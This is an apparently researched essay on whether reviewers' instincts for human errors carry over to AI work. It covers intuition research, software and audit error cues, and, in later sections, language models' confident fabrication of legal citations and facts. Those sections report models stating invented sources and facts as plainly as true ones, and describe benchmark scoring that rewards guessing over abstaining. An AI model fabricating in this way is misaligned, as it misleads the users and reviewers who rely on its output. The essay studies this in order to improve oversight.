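# Do Experts' Instincts About Human Mistakes Work on AI Errors?

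## When expert intuition can be trusted

In expert review, a person who knows a field checks someone else's work, as when a senior lawyer reads a junior's contract, an auditor goes through a client's accounts, or a programmer reads a colleague's code change before release. Reviewers seldom have time to verify everything, so much of the skill lies in knowing where to look. An experienced reviewer can often leaf through a long document and stop at the page with the mistake. Experienced reviewers have learned error cues, which are features of the work or its circumstances that they take as signs of a nearby error, such as a deadline the author barely met or a paragraph that is vague where it should be exact. They use these cues to build error heuristics, which are learned, often unspoken rules for where to look for errors and what to take on trust.

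Until recently, reviewers learned those rules from other people's work. They now also check work from AI systems, mostly language models. A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict what comes next, and uses this to write text or code on request. An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, so that it can search the web, run code or edit files over many steps with little supervision. Someone reviewing an agent's work may receive the finished product and a log of the steps, but the log is often too long to read.

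An expert reviewing AI work still reads it, decides which parts to verify, and then accepts it, corrects it or sends it back. But the errors may not be where she learned to look when reviewing human work. Psychologists have argued since the 1950s about the broader question of when to trust a professional's intuition.

### Intuition as recognition

Herbert Simon, a founder of both cognitive psychology and artificial intelligence, wrote that intuition is "nothing more and nothing less than recognition." He argued that a cue in the situation gives the expert access to information stored in memory, and that information supplies the answer. On this account, an experienced nurse who senses that a patient is getting worse does the same sort of thing as a person who notices that a friend looks tired.

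The account grew out of research on chess. The Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot asked chess masters to think aloud over a position. Larrick and Feiler (2015) recount in *Expertise in Decision Making* that the masters quickly came up with a few very good moves, while novices considered more moves with less direction. Simon and William Chase then gave players a brief look at a board and asked them to reconstruct it. Masters easily beat novices when the position came from a real game, but had no advantage when the pieces were arranged at random. Chase and Simon estimated that a master remembers 50,000 to 100,000 patterns, which take about a decade of serious play to acquire.

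The chess masters had the same training and saw the same pieces in both conditions, but their advantage vanished on the random boards because the pieces were no longer where games tend to leave them. If Simon is right, a reviewer's instinct for mistakes is also a memory of patterns, in this case of how people's work tends to go wrong. That instinct should stay reliable as long as the work keeps going wrong in those ways.

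### Two conditions

Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, concluded that an expert's intuition deserves trust when two conditions hold. The environment must contain adequately valid cues, meaning stable relationships between things a person could notice and what is actually the case or will happen next. The person must also have had an adequate opportunity to learn those cues, through long practice with quick and unambiguous feedback. Kahneman had spent much of his career showing that intuitive judgment fails, while Klein had spent much of his studying people whose intuition succeeds, such as fire commanders. They set out to examine their differences and were surprised to find that they mostly agreed.

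Kahneman and Klein's best example comes from a neonatal intensive care unit. Beth Crandall and Karen Getchell-Reiter studied nurses who could identify infants with life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive. At first the nurses could not explain how they did it. The researchers asked them about specific incidents and identified a set of cues, some of which had not yet appeared in the medical or nursing literature. A later study confirmed the findings with nurses at another hospital and used them to create a training programme. Kahneman and Klein don't report how often the nurses were right, and interviews about remembered cases tend to bring up hunches that came true, so the example is better evidence that the cues exist than that the nurses were usually right.

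A few of the infants' cues were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults, which bears directly on the review of AI work. A nurse who had trained on adult wards and relied on those cues in the neonatal unit would have worried about the wrong babies, even though her experience was real and her cues were valid for adults.

Kahneman and Klein contrast the nurses with traders who pick stocks. If public information could predict how a stock will do, buyers would already have acted on it and the price would reflect it, so traders have no cues left to learn, even with years of experience. Kahneman and Klein also put long-range political forecasting in this category, citing Philip Tetlock's fifteen-year study, in which experienced experts did no better than untrained newspaper readers. A single job can include both learnable and unlearnable judgments. Larrick and Feiler point out that a financial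 analyst can learn to value a company well, because earnings and growth are good cues to value, but cannot learn to predict which way its price will move.

A cue can be valid without being certain. Kahneman and Klein count poker as a high-validity environment because good players make better bets over time, even though they lose many hands. When cues exist but are weak, people do badly and simple statistical formulas do better. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 comparisons, mostly from clinical psychology and medicine, in which the formula beat the professional in 63 studies, the professional won in 8, and 65 showed no difference. They think formulas do better because people have trouble noticing weak regularities and are inconsistent in applying the ones they notice. So if AI errors turn out to be only faintly regular, software might detect a pattern that no reviewer would ever develop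 a feel for. Kahneman and Klein add that such a formula is worth building only if changing conditions are unlikely to make it obsolete.

### Why confidence does not help

Kahneman and Klein conclude that reviewers cannot tell from how a hunch feels whether it rests on skill. An answer that comes from years of practice feels the same as one that comes from a mental shortcut.

As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training and felt strongly that he knew how each one would do. Results from the officer school showed that his assessments had almost no predictive value. His confidence persisted even after he saw the results, and he called this the illusion of validity.

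People's confidence seems to depend largely on whether the information fits together, and much less on its quality. In an interview with McKinsey, Kahneman said that people who can construct a simple and coherent story will feel confident "regardless of how well grounded it is in reality." This is a problem for reviewers, because a well-organised document with a consistent argument makes it easy to construct such a story. According to Larrick and Feiler, when people say they are 90% confident in a prediction, they are typically right about 70% of the time.

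In some professions, confidence matches accuracy. On days when American meteorologists gave a 90% chance of rain, it rained 90% of the time. They forecast every day and find out within a day whether they were right, so they can learn how confident to be. Confidence can be informative only when a person has already met the two conditions, so a reviewer can't tell whether she has met them for AI work by asking herself how sure she feels.

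### Wicked environments

Bad feedback can do more damage than no feedback. The psychologist Robin Hogarth took his standard example from the medical writer Lewis Thomas. Early in the twentieth century, a physician in a New York hospital had a reputation for diagnosing typhoid before anyone else could. He believed he could detect the disease from the tongue, so he felt his patients' tongues and predicted typhoid. His predictions always came true because he did not wash his hands between patients and was infecting them.

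The story is a secondhand anecdote, but its mechanism is clear enough. The physician had plenty of practice and plenty of feedback, all of it confirming a cue that predicted nothing until he acted on it. Hogarth called such settings, where feedback is poor, misleading or missing, wicked learning environments, and contrasted them with kind ones, where feedback is accurate and plentiful. *Deciding analytically or trusting your intuition* (Hogarth, 2002) warned that people in a wicked environment can learn to have confidence in responses that are quite inaccurate.

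Reviewing is partly a wicked learning environment even when all the authors are human. Larrick and Feiler describe managers who see how the people they hired turn out but never how the rejected candidates would have done. A reviewer is in a similar position with the pages she skips. If she checks the numbers and finds a mistake, she learns that numbers are a good place to look. If there was a worse mistake in the text she took on trust, she may hear of it months later or never. Over the years, her record will seem to support whatever habits she started with.

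Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer (2015), in *The Two Settings of Kind and Wicked Learning Environments*, later restated the idea in a way that closely fits a change of author from human to AI. They separate the setting where a person learns a lesson from the setting where they apply it, and ask how well the two match. Their running example is a personnel manager who has learned from past applicants how test scores relate to job performance. If the new applicants resemble the old ones, apart from random variation, the environment is kind. If the local university has lowered its admission standards and the manager does not know, he keeps using a relationship he learned from a different population. In the most extreme cases, the two settings have nothing in common and the cue is irrelevant to the outcome.

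For a reviewer, the learning setting is human work and the target setting is AI work. How much they overlap is an empirical question, and they may well overlap in part. Hogarth and his colleagues also say that people who don't know whether the settings match usually assume they do. That assumption takes the least thought, and even someone who suspects a mismatch has no obvious way to correct for it. A reviewer whose colleague pastes AI text into a report without mentioning it is like the manager whose pool of applicants changed. A reviewer who knows the source has a warning, but she still has nothing to replace her old cues.

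### Tasks decide more than people do

The psychologist James Shanteau noticed that researchers who debunked experts had mostly studied people who judge behaviour, such as clinical psychologists, while those who praised experts had mostly studied people who work on things that stay constant, such as physicists. *Competence in experts* (Shanteau, 1992) argued that competence depends on the characteristics of the task as well as the expert's knowledge and temperament, and that researchers had neglected the task.

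Kahneman and Klein reproduce Shanteau's classification of professions by how well their experts performed. Livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, soil judges, chess masters, physicists, mathematicians, accountants, grain inspectors, photo interpreters and insurance analysts performed well. Stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, psychiatrists, college admissions officers, court judges, personnel selectors and intelligence analysts performed poorly. Differences in the tasks explain this better than differences in the experts' intelligence. Shanteau's favourable characteristics include predictable outcomes, ample experience, good feedback and material that does not change while the expert examines it. Grain inspectors, for example, examine similar, unchanging samples and can find out whether their judgments were right.

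Evidence from within a single profession supports the same conclusion. *The Importance of the Task in Analyzing Expert Judgment (1997)* compared forecasts of temperature and precipitation and found that the two tasks differed much more than the forecasters did. Weather forecasters are well trained and tend to agree with one another, so individuals may differ more in other professions. Kahneman and Klein accept that talent matters, since not every dedicated chess player becomes a grandmaster, but talent can't help when a task offers no cues.

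Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both of Shanteau's lists. They showed real skill in some of their activities and little in others, which Kahneman and Klein call fractionated expertise and regard as the rule among professionals. For example, they say an auditor may be expert with "hard" data such as accounts receivable, the money that customers owe a firm, but do much less well with "soft" data such as indications of fraud. This example comes from a personal communication from Shanteau, so it is only informed opinion. It does fit the research on auditors, which had produced mixed results on whether experience improves judgment. Bonner (1990) suggested in *Experience Effects in Auditing* that earlier researchers had overlooked what knowledge each task requires and when auditors normally acquire it.

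The auditor gets no signal when she moves from a task where her intuition is reliable to one where it isn't, because she does both in the same office, on the same books and under the same job title. A lawyer who reviews a junior's memo in the morning and a language model's memo in the afternoon may be making the same kind of move, with no difference in format to mark it.

Kahneman and Klein differ in emphasis over what happens when experts reach the limits of their skill. Klein stresses that real experts notice when a case is strange. Some physicians sense that a set of symptoms fits no familiar category and begin a deliberate search, and engineers and weather forecasters tend to decline questions outside their competence. Kahneman focuses on professionals who know a great deal, have often been proved right on short-term questions, and carry that confidence over to questions where they have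 no skill. Both patterns occur. Which one applies to a reviewer reading an AI draft probably depends on whether the draft looks strange, and most text from language models doesn't, because the models learned from human writing.

### Putting a number on a cue

Testing whether an old cue still works requires a measure of cue validity, which is how strongly the cue is actually associated with error. A convenient measure is the likelihood ratio, or how often the cue appears in wrong work divided by how often it appears in correct work.

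> likelihood ratio = P(cue | error) ÷ P(cue | no error)

Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then gives the effect of seeing the cue:

> odds of error after seeing the cue = odds of error before × likelihood ratio

In a hypothetical batch of 1,000 contract clauses, 50 are wrong, so the odds that a given clause is wrong are 50 to 950, or 1 to 19. Vague wording appears in 40% of the wrong clauses and 10% of the correct ones. The likelihood ratio is therefore 4, which raises the odds for a vague clause to 4 to 19 and the probability of error from 5% to about 17%. A reviewer with the sound instinct to check only the vague clauses will read 115 of them (20 wrong, 95 correct) and catch 40% of the errors in about 12% of the batch. Auditors would call this a directed sample rather than a random one, because she chose clauses where she expected errors.

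Suppose a different author writes the contracts, again with 50 errors, and vague wording appears in 10% of both the wrong and the correct clauses. The likelihood ratio is then 1. A reviewer who reads the 100 vague clauses will find 5 errors, the same as the average for 100 clauses chosen at random. If the cue is rarer in wrong clauses than in correct ones, the ratio falls below 1 and the reviewer would do better to choose at random. The nurse from the adult ward is in that position when an infant's signs are the reverse of an adult's.

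The absence of a cue can also be informative, and reviewers rely on it for most of what they take on trust. In the first batch, a clause with no vague wording has a 3.4% chance of being wrong, down from 5%, so reviewers can relax somewhat. In the second batch, the chance stays at 5%, so the absence of vague wording is no reason to relax.

The formula also separates general suspicion from evidence about a particular item, which reviewers confuse. Someone who hears that a language model makes many mistakes, and resolves to be suspicious, has raised the odds in the "before" column. That is a reason to check more, but it doesn't help with where to check, because the likelihood ratio has not changed. A reviewer who sees several cues at once should multiply their ratios only if the cues occur independently of each other, both among wrong items and among correct ones. If sloppy footnotes and inconsistent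 spelling both come from one rushed evening, counting them separately overstates the evidence. Kahneman and Klein note a similar problem in ordinary judgment, where redundant and flimsy evidence still produces a great deal of confidence.

### The argument that intuition misfires

With these pieces in place, the case against relying on reviewers' instincts for AI work runs as follows.

1. Reviewers rely on error cues that they learned from human work.
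2. Errors in AI work do not carry those cues.
3. Reviewers use the cues on AI work anyway.
4. AI work does not satisfy the two conditions under which reviewers could learn new cues.

Reviewers' intuition therefore misleads them about AI work. They look for errors in places where errors are no more common than elsewhere, and they feel reassured about the rest.

The claim that AI errors lack the familiar cues draws on three patterns that users and researchers often report: invented material stated confidently, single mistakes in otherwise flawless work, and failures on easy items alongside successes on hard ones. In the terms above, the claim is that the likelihood ratios of the old cues have dropped to about 1. This is an empirical claim that may not hold for every cue, since language models learned from human text and may have picked up some human habits of error. If only some of the cues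 still work, the reviewer has fractionated expertise and needs to find out which cues she can still rely on.

Reviewers will probably keep using the old cues, because people assume by default that new cases resemble old ones, as Hogarth and his colleagues describe. But they might stop, since Klein's physicians notice when a case fits nothing they know. A reviewer who gave up the old cues would have no guide at all. That may be a smaller problem than being misled, because a person who knows she has no guide can read everything or sample at random.

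The claim about learning is needed to show that intuition will keep misfiring, since the other three claims establish only that it misfires today. Kahneman and Klein write that where simple, valid cues exist, people will find them, given enough experience and rapid feedback. So the argument holds only if AI errors have no regularity that a person could pick up, reviewers get too little feedback, or new models change the errors faster than anyone can learn them. Hogarth and colleagues generally treat changing environments as wicked, except when the change follows a pattern, as the seasons do. The answer may also differ by trade. A programmer whose tests fail within minutes has a far better chance of learning where a language model goes wrong than a lawyer, who may wait years for a dispute to expose a bad clause.

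## The cues that reveal human mistakes

The case against trusting reviewers' instincts on AI work assumes that those instincts succeed on human work. *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes* (2025), an essay by security technologist Bruce Schneier and data scientist Nathan Sanders, describes four patterns in human error that might explain why they do. People make mistakes at the edge of what they know, which is why most of us would fail at calculus. Their mistakes cluster, so one calculus mistake suggests others. They make more mistakes when tired or distracted. And they often know what they don't know, so someone who is bad at calculus will answer many calculus questions with "I don't know".

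Institutions have long used these regularities. Casinos rotate their dealers because a dealer who does the same task for too long makes mistakes, and hospital staff count the surgical instruments before they finish an operation. Schneier and Sanders think language models break the pattern because their errors come at seemingly random times, don't cluster around particular topics, and are stated as confidently as correct answers. They acknowledge that people share some of these oddities. For example, small changes in the wording of a question can change a model's answer, just as they can change people's answers to an opinion poll. The essay includes no measurements of the four human regularities, so the evidence for them has to come from elsewhere.

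In *Human Error* (1990), the psychologist James Reason separated slips and lapses, in which a person has the right plan but carries it out wrongly or forgets a step, from mistakes, in which the plan itself is wrong. A bookkeeper who types 1,450 instead of 1,540 has made a slip, while one who applies the wrong depreciation rule but does the arithmetic perfectly has made a mistake. Slips may be easier for a reviewer to spot because they come from poor attention, which is likely to leave other traces on the page, whereas work based on a wrong plan can be very tidy.

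### Late nights and new developers

Software is a good place to test cues because programmers save their changes in batches called commits, each recorded with an author, a time and a short description. Eyolfson, Tan and Lam (2011) used these records in *Do Time of Day and Developer Experience Affect Commit Bugginess?* to study the Linux kernel (the core of the Linux operating system) and the database PostgreSQL. They added Xorg, a program that manages graphical displays, in *Correlations between Bugginess and Time-Based Commit Characteristics*.

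The researchers looked for commits with the word "fix" in their descriptions, traced which earlier commit had last changed the repaired lines, and counted that earlier commit as buggy. The method is rough. When they checked 200 commits per project by hand, 75% to 87% of the supposed fixes were real, and the search had found 64% to 73% of all the real fixes. Some of the "buggy" code was also correct when it was written, and changed later only because the requirements did.

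| Project | Buggy, all commits | Buggy, midnight to 4 AM | Buggy, 8 AM to noon | Likelihood ratio of a commit between midnight and 4 AM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linux kernel | 25.6% | 29.4% | 22.6% | 1.2 |
| PostgreSQL | 24.3% | 26.5% | 19.8% | 1.1 |
| Xorg | 20.3% | 24.1% | 18.0% | 1.2 |

Commits made in the middle of the night were more likely than average to need a later fix in all three projects, and the difference is too consistent to be chance. But the last column, calculated from the percentages using Bayes' rule, shows that knowing the time of a commit would help a reviewer only a little. Of 100 Linux commits made in the middle of the night, about 29 would later need a fix, compared with about 26 of 100 picked at random.

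The author's seniority is a slightly better cue. Linux developers with less than two years on the project wrote buggy commits about 30% of the time, against 21% for the others. Each group wrote about half of the commits, so the likelihood ratio for a junior author is about 1.25. The time-of-day pattern appeared in both groups, so it isn't just a result of junior developers working late. Eyolfson and colleagues decline to say what causes the pattern. They also point out that senior developers may write more complex code, whose bugs are harder to find, which would make their bug rate look lower than it is.

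Other plausible cues did not carry over from one project to the next, even though people wrote all of the code. Earlier researchers had found that Friday was the worst day for bugs in Mozilla and Eclipse, but Eyolfson and colleagues found only small weekday differences, which varied between projects. Developers who committed daily wrote less buggy code than average in Linux, while less frequent contributors did better in Xorg. Developers who had written more code tended to introduce fewer bugs in PostgreSQL, but there was no clear pattern in Linux or Xorg.

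She would also have learned slowly from the bugs that tests missed. Tests give programmers quick feedback, but the average bug lasted 1.4 years in Linux, 2.4 in Xorg and 3.1 in PostgreSQL before someone fixed it.

### Careless names

Programmers also judge code by how it reads. A programmer who gives a variable or function a cryptic or sloppy name may not have understood the problem. Butler, Wermelinger and colleagues (2010), in *Exploring the Influence of Identifier Names on Code Quality*, tested this on eight projects written in Java. They checked the names in each method (a small, self-contained block of code) against a set of style guidelines, then compared the results with warnings from FindBugs, a program that scans code for patterns that often indicate a defect.

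In JFreeChart, a library for drawing charts, 103 of the 140 methods with a lower-priority warning contained a name with words or abbreviations that were not in the dictionary, compared with 2,925 of the 8,090 methods without one. That gives a likelihood ratio of about 2, which is better than any of the time-based cues. But warnings were rare, so 97% of the methods with these odd names had no warning. The absence of odd names is more useful to a reviewer, because methods without them had a 0.7% chance of a warning, compared with 1.7% overall.

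The results varied a lot between projects. In JasperReports, a reporting tool with commercial backing, methods with non-dictionary names had fewer lower-priority warnings than the rest. This relationship reversed when Butler and colleagues added to the dictionary any unfamiliar word that the project used in ten or more names. The team had its own vocabulary, and a name was a bad sign only if it was odd by the team's standards. FindBugs warnings are also not confirmed defects, and the researchers did not check how many were false alarms. Their strongest and most consistent finding was that poor names tend to appear in complicated code that is hard to maintain, which is not necessarily wrong.

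### What auditors find

Neither of these studies shows that reviewers use the cues. Evidence from auditing comes closer, because auditors record how they found each misstatement (an error in a client's accounts). *Auditor Detected Misstatements and the Effect of Information Technology* (Austen, Eilifsen and Messier, 2003) uses this information from 58 audits by six Norwegian firms for the 1997 financial year, and compares it with data from the 1980s.

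In the older data, auditors first noticed 50% of misstatements through attention-directing procedures, in which they look for something unexpected by, for example, comparing this year's balances with last year's, asking the client's staff, or following up expectations from the previous audit. These methods resemble an experienced reviewer's sense of where to look. In the Norwegian data, auditors found only 29% of misstatements this way and 62% through detailed checks of documents, calculations and account balances. Austen and colleagues think that auditors had simply chosen to do more detailed testing, so the drop does not prove that the old cues had stopped working.

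The causes of the errors also match what a reviewer would expect from people. Auditors attributed 21% of the misstatements to insufficient accounting knowledge, 15% to errors of judgment, and 17% to personnel problems such as carelessness, time pressure and new staff. Only 10% were mechanical errors. If these labels are right, many misstatements were closer to what Reason calls mistakes than to what he calls slips, and a reviewer who looked only for signs of carelessness would have missed them. Austen and colleagues also cite Eilifsen and Messier's review of earlier research, which found that most detected misstatements occur in a small number of accounts. This gives some support to the claim that human errors cluster.

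In data from 1988, auditors blamed incorrect manual calculation for 40% of misstatements. By 1997 the figure was 8%, while the share they attributed to missing controls (the routine checks that a company builds into its own bookkeeping) had risen from 24% to 47%. The researchers suggest that computerised accounting explains the shift, although they compared different firms and cannot rule out other reasons. An auditor who had learned in the 1980s to re-add the client's columns would have found far fewer mistakes that way ten years later, even though people were still doing the bookkeeping, with different tools.

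All of these figures describe errors that somebody found. Caster, Massey and Wright (2000), in *Research on the Nature, Characteristics, and Causes of Accounting Errors*, point out that studies of misstatements assume the undetected ones are either few or similar to the detected ones. An auditor's record, like any reviewer's, can therefore seem to confirm her habits if she never sees what she missed. The software records have a milder version of this problem because they contain only the bugs that someone later repaired.

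### Why sloppy work is often wrong work

Reviewers can treat a typo in a contract as a sign of possible errors in the payment terms, because both may have the same cause. An author who is tired, rushed or out of her depth tends to write worse sentences and get more things wrong, and the reviewer can see the sentences without checking the facts. Rapley (2024) uses the same reasoning to study audits, since outsiders cannot observe the work itself. Audit reports go through rigorous preparation and review, so Rapley takes errors in a report as a sign that the audit behind it was ineffective.

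A made-up example shows how strong such a cue can be. Suppose an author wrote 250 pages of a 1,000-page file in a hurry and the rest with care. A hurried page has a 20% chance of a factual error and a 60% chance of a typo. A careful page has a 4% chance of a factual error and a 10% chance of a typo. Typos and factual errors have no other connection. The file then has 80 wrong pages, of which 33 contain a typo, and 920 correct pages, of which 192 do. Typos therefore appear on 41% of wrong pages and 21% of correct pages, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 2.

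A typo only doubles the odds of an error, even though hurried pages are five times as likely to be wrong and six times as likely to contain a typo. The typo suggests that the author hurried, but not every typo comes from hurry, and not every hurried page is wrong. Cues in real code may be so weak for the same reason. In this example, the typo adds nothing once the reviewer knows which pages the author rushed, because hurried pages with typos are no more likely to be wrong than hurried pages without them.

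The cue therefore depends on the surface and the content getting the same amount of care. If a copy editor corrects every typo in the file, the 80 wrong pages will still be wrong, but the reviewer will have lost her clue. Spellcheckers, templates and assistants who tidy up a manager's draft remove such clues from human work all the time.

Research papers can contain mistakes even after authors and editors have polished them heavily. For *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) built a checker on OpenAI's GPT-5 and ran it on 2,500 papers from leading AI conferences and a journal. It flagged an average of 4.7 objective mistakes per paper, such as wrong formulas or miscalculated tables, and at least one in 99% of papers. The researchers examined 316 of the flagged mistakes and confirmed 263. Most were minor, but depending on the venue, 24% to 36% of papers had at least one that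 might affect how a reader interprets the results.

Some of the newer papers may include text from language models, but the checker also flagged about four mistakes per paper in conference papers from 2018 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Bianchi and colleagues didn't compare polished papers with badly presented ones, so their results don't give a likelihood ratio for polish, but they do show that a professional-looking paper by human authors usually contains several mistakes.

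Admitted ignorance is the least tested of the four regularities. Some writers help reviewers by marking passages they are unsure of, with a question mark in the margin or a note asking a colleague to check. But people tend to be overconfident, so the lack of a mark is weak evidence that a passage is right. Someone who applies the wrong rule because she has never heard of the right one has no reason to mark the passage.

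### Knowing the author and knowing the subject

Experienced reviewers also catch errors in a second way, which has little to do with how the author worked. Eyolfson and colleagues illustrate their method with an invented commit that happens to contain both kinds of evidence. A programmer called Bob adds code that should send ASCII characters, which are numbered 0 to 127, to one routine and all others to another. He describes the change as "I hope this works." His code checks whether the character's number is at most 128.

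The description is an error cue because it suggests that Bob was unsure, and unsure programmers probably write more bugs. But a reviewer can also find the bug without knowing anything about Bob. ASCII numbers run from 0 to 127, so the test lets through one character too many. Knowing the ASCII range is domain knowledge, which reviewers also use when they think that a number cannot be right, that a court has no jurisdiction over a case, or that a dose would kill the patient.

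The likelihood ratio for a remark like Bob's depends on the habits of whoever writes the remarks. The ratio for a violation of a known fact is very high for every author, because correct work almost never contains one. But authors can differ in the share of their errors that violate known facts. If one author's wrong figures are far too high or low and another's are all plausible, a reviewer who relies on her sense of what is possible will catch most of the first author's errors and few of the second's.

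Domain knowledge helps an expert catch a mistake only if she applies it to the right line. She doesn't have time to check every line closely, so error cues often decide which ones she checks. One mistake that Bianchi and colleagues confirmed was in a 2018 paper on word embeddings, which represent words as numbers. The paper described a dataset as having 30 million pairs of items and reported training on the first 15 million. The dataset has about 0.3 million pairs. Anyone who knew it well could have seen that the figure was impossible, but the sentence looks like any other description of a dataset, and it got through peer review.

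## Confident fabrication

A language model asked for legal precedents may return a case with plausible parties, a volume, a page number and a quotation from the judge, even though no court decided that case. This is fabrication, which means presenting invented content, such as a source, quotation or result, as real. People more often call it hallucination, but that word also covers other plausible falsehoods from a model, such as a wrong date of birth.

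### Slips, misreadings and lies

In April 2026 Gabriel Gorenstein, a federal magistrate judge in New York, sanctioned a lawyer $2,500 for two briefs full of bad citations. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Finds AI Hallucinations in Filing by Former State Senate Candidate* (2026) reproduces the test he used to decide which citations were fabricated. He excluded real cases cited with a wrong page number or name, and real cases whose holdings the lawyer had completely mischaracterised. He counted a case as fabricated only if no case by that name could be found, or if the case was not at the location she cited and had nothing to do with her point.

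James Reason would call a wrong page number a slip, and a mischaracterised holding may be a misreading. In both cases, a reviewer can open the cited document and see what went wrong, but a fabricated citation has no document to open.

A model's fabrication also differs from a lie. A person who makes up a source knows it and usually has a reason, so a reviewer who suspects lying can ask which claims the author most needed to support. A lawyer who pastes in a model's invented case often believes it is real, and may not have needed it. Damien Charlotin, a French legal researcher who keeps a database of such incidents, told the news agency AFP that some lawyers win despite the invented material because they were right on the merits (The Straits Times, *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs*, 2026).

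Before language models, inventing a source took deliberate effort and could end a career, so a complete citation was good evidence that the source existed. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) examined references in computing education papers. Its conservative manual check of 464 suspicious references confirmed 30 as fabricated, in 14 papers, all from 2025 onwards. The check may have missed older fakes, but if scholars had been inventing references at any noticeable rate, some should have turned up in the dataset's earlier years. Reviewers who never checked whether a source existed were therefore rarely misled, and had little reason to start checking.

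### Why models invent things

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, trace the problem to two stages of a model's development. In the first, pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word across a huge body of text. It gets recurring patterns right, such as spelling, grammar and the layout of a legal citation. A person's birthday follows no pattern, so the model can't work it out if the text never mentions it. But sentences that state a birthday end in a date, so the model still assigns some probability to each possible date and completes the sentence with one of them.

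Fabrications look convincing because a model's training data contains a vast number of citations but mentions the particular case perhaps once or never. When people are tired, the form of their work tends to get worse along with the content, but a model can produce perfect form even when it has no content to put in it.

Kalai and colleagues make the argument precise with a yes-or-no test of whether a statement is true. They mix equal numbers of true statements and random false ones, and label a statement true if the model gives it a probability above a set threshold. They then prove that the model generates errors at a rate at least about twice the test's error rate, minus some corrections. When nothing in the training text separates a true birthday from a false one, the test often fails, so the model must often write false birthdays.

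For arbitrary facts like these, the share of false answers should be at least about as large as the share of training facts that appear exactly once. The link comes from a method Alan Turing developed for estimating what a sample has missed. If a fifth of the items in a sample occur only once, the next item has roughly a one-in-five chance of being new. The number of facts the model saw once therefore indicates how many it never saw.

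Suppose the training text contains 100 million statements of people's birthdays, and 20 million of them, or 20%, are about someone whose birthday appears nowhere else. The theorem in the 2025 paper starts from that 20% and subtracts two small corrections, totaling about 2 percentage points here. A calibrated model, meaning one whose probabilities match how often things occur in its training text, would then give a false birthday at least 18% of the time. The bound would not apply to a model that always answered "I don't know", but that model would predict text poorly.

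The bound explains invented sources less well than invented birthdays. Published papers and court decisions usually appear in several places because other people cite them, so the argument applies best to obscure ones. The bound also describes models just after pretraining, before developers train them extensively to be accurate.

Kalai and colleagues think the second stage fails to remove fabrication because of how developers score their models. Most tests award one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, so a model that always guesses scores higher than one that answers "I don't know" when unsure. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined used this right-or-wrong scoring. If a wrong answer lost three points, guessing would raise a model's average score only when it was more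 than 75% likely to be right.

The follow-up, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), includes an experiment with four leading models and 4,326 factual questions. Each model attempted every question twice and gave no final answer if it judged the two attempts inconsistent. This reduced wrong answers in every model, but it also reduced correct ones, so a developer who looks only at accuracy would reject a change that makes the model more honest.

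Kalai and colleagues, most of whom worked at OpenAI, put much of the blame on benchmarks, but developers can still build models that decline to answer more often. They compare two OpenAI models, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini. On one test, o4-mini answered almost every question and got more than three-quarters wrong, while GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer. OpenAI acknowledges in its summary of the research, *Why language models hallucinate*, that hallucinations are not inevitable because a model can abstain.

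A reviewer usually cannot see any of the model's uncertainty. When Kalai and colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday, and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. Anyone who saw all three would know not to trust them, but someone reviewing a finished biography would see only one date, stated as plainly as everything else in it.

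### How often it happens

Current models fabricate less than those of a year ago, but they still often do so when they can't answer a question. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, tests factual recall in its *AA-Omniscience* benchmark with 6,000 questions in fields such as law, health and business. The index rewards correct answers, penalises wrong ones and ignores refusals, so a model with equal numbers of right and wrong answers scores 0. The best model in the company's original paper scored 4.8. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led with 44.

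Claude Fable 5.1, one point behind, answered 67% of the questions correctly, more than any other model. If the index is the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones, as its description suggests, Fable 5.1 answered about 24% wrongly and declined or half-answered the other 9%. So when it did not answer correctly, it gave a wrong answer about seven times in ten.

Artificial Analysis calls this last figure the hallucination rate, and it varies widely between models. When the benchmark launched, Artificial Analysis (2025) put Claude 4.5 Haiku at 28%, with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro more than three times as high. In the 2026 results, the lowest rate was 1%, from a very small model that presumably declines almost every question it cannot answer. The rate is therefore a poor guide to how many errors a document will contain unless one also knows how hard the questions were for that model.

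Search tools help because the model can look up a document instead of relying on its training, but they do not eliminate fabrication. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article that found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in legal research systems that retrieve documents before they answer. Lawyers now use newer systems, but Charlotin's database lists commercial legal tools, including CoCounsel and LexisNexis's Protégé, in court decisions from April 2026 about fabricated cases. These entries cannot give a rate because no one counts the filings without errors. Kalai and colleagues suggest that some fabrication would persist because the usual scoring still rewards a guess when a search finds nothing useful.

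The count of legal cases is at least large enough to show a trend. Charlotin had identified 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026, according to Robert (2026) in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*. He logged 462 in the first quarter of the year, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth. He largely credits better models and tools for the decline, and doesn't think the total is high, all things considered. With a few exceptions, he only includes cases in which a court found or implied that someone relied on invented material, so the count leaves out fabrications that nobody noticed. The counts for recent quarters may also rise as more decisions come to light.

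### Who noticed, and how

Many of the lawyers in these cases were experienced. A federal prosecutor with thirty years' experience resigned in March 2026 after filing a brief with fabricated quotations, and a solo practitioner with forty years' experience used Microsoft's Copilot to find supporting cases over a weekend and never checked that they existed, as National Law Review's *Don't Let Your Lawyer's AI Problem Become Yours* reports. These lawyers did little or no review, so their cases are better evidence of skipped checks than of failed instincts.

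A Louisiana case from the same year, which AFP also covered, is more informative. A lawyer drafted a brief with Claude, and his law clerk found fabricated quotations in the draft. The lawyer asked Claude to correct them and filed the result without reading it. Judge Jerry Edwards Jr then found seven quotations that either did not appear in the cited decisions or misrepresented them. The clerk's discovery was a strong sign that other quotations might be false, but the lawyer treated it as a list of errors to fix.

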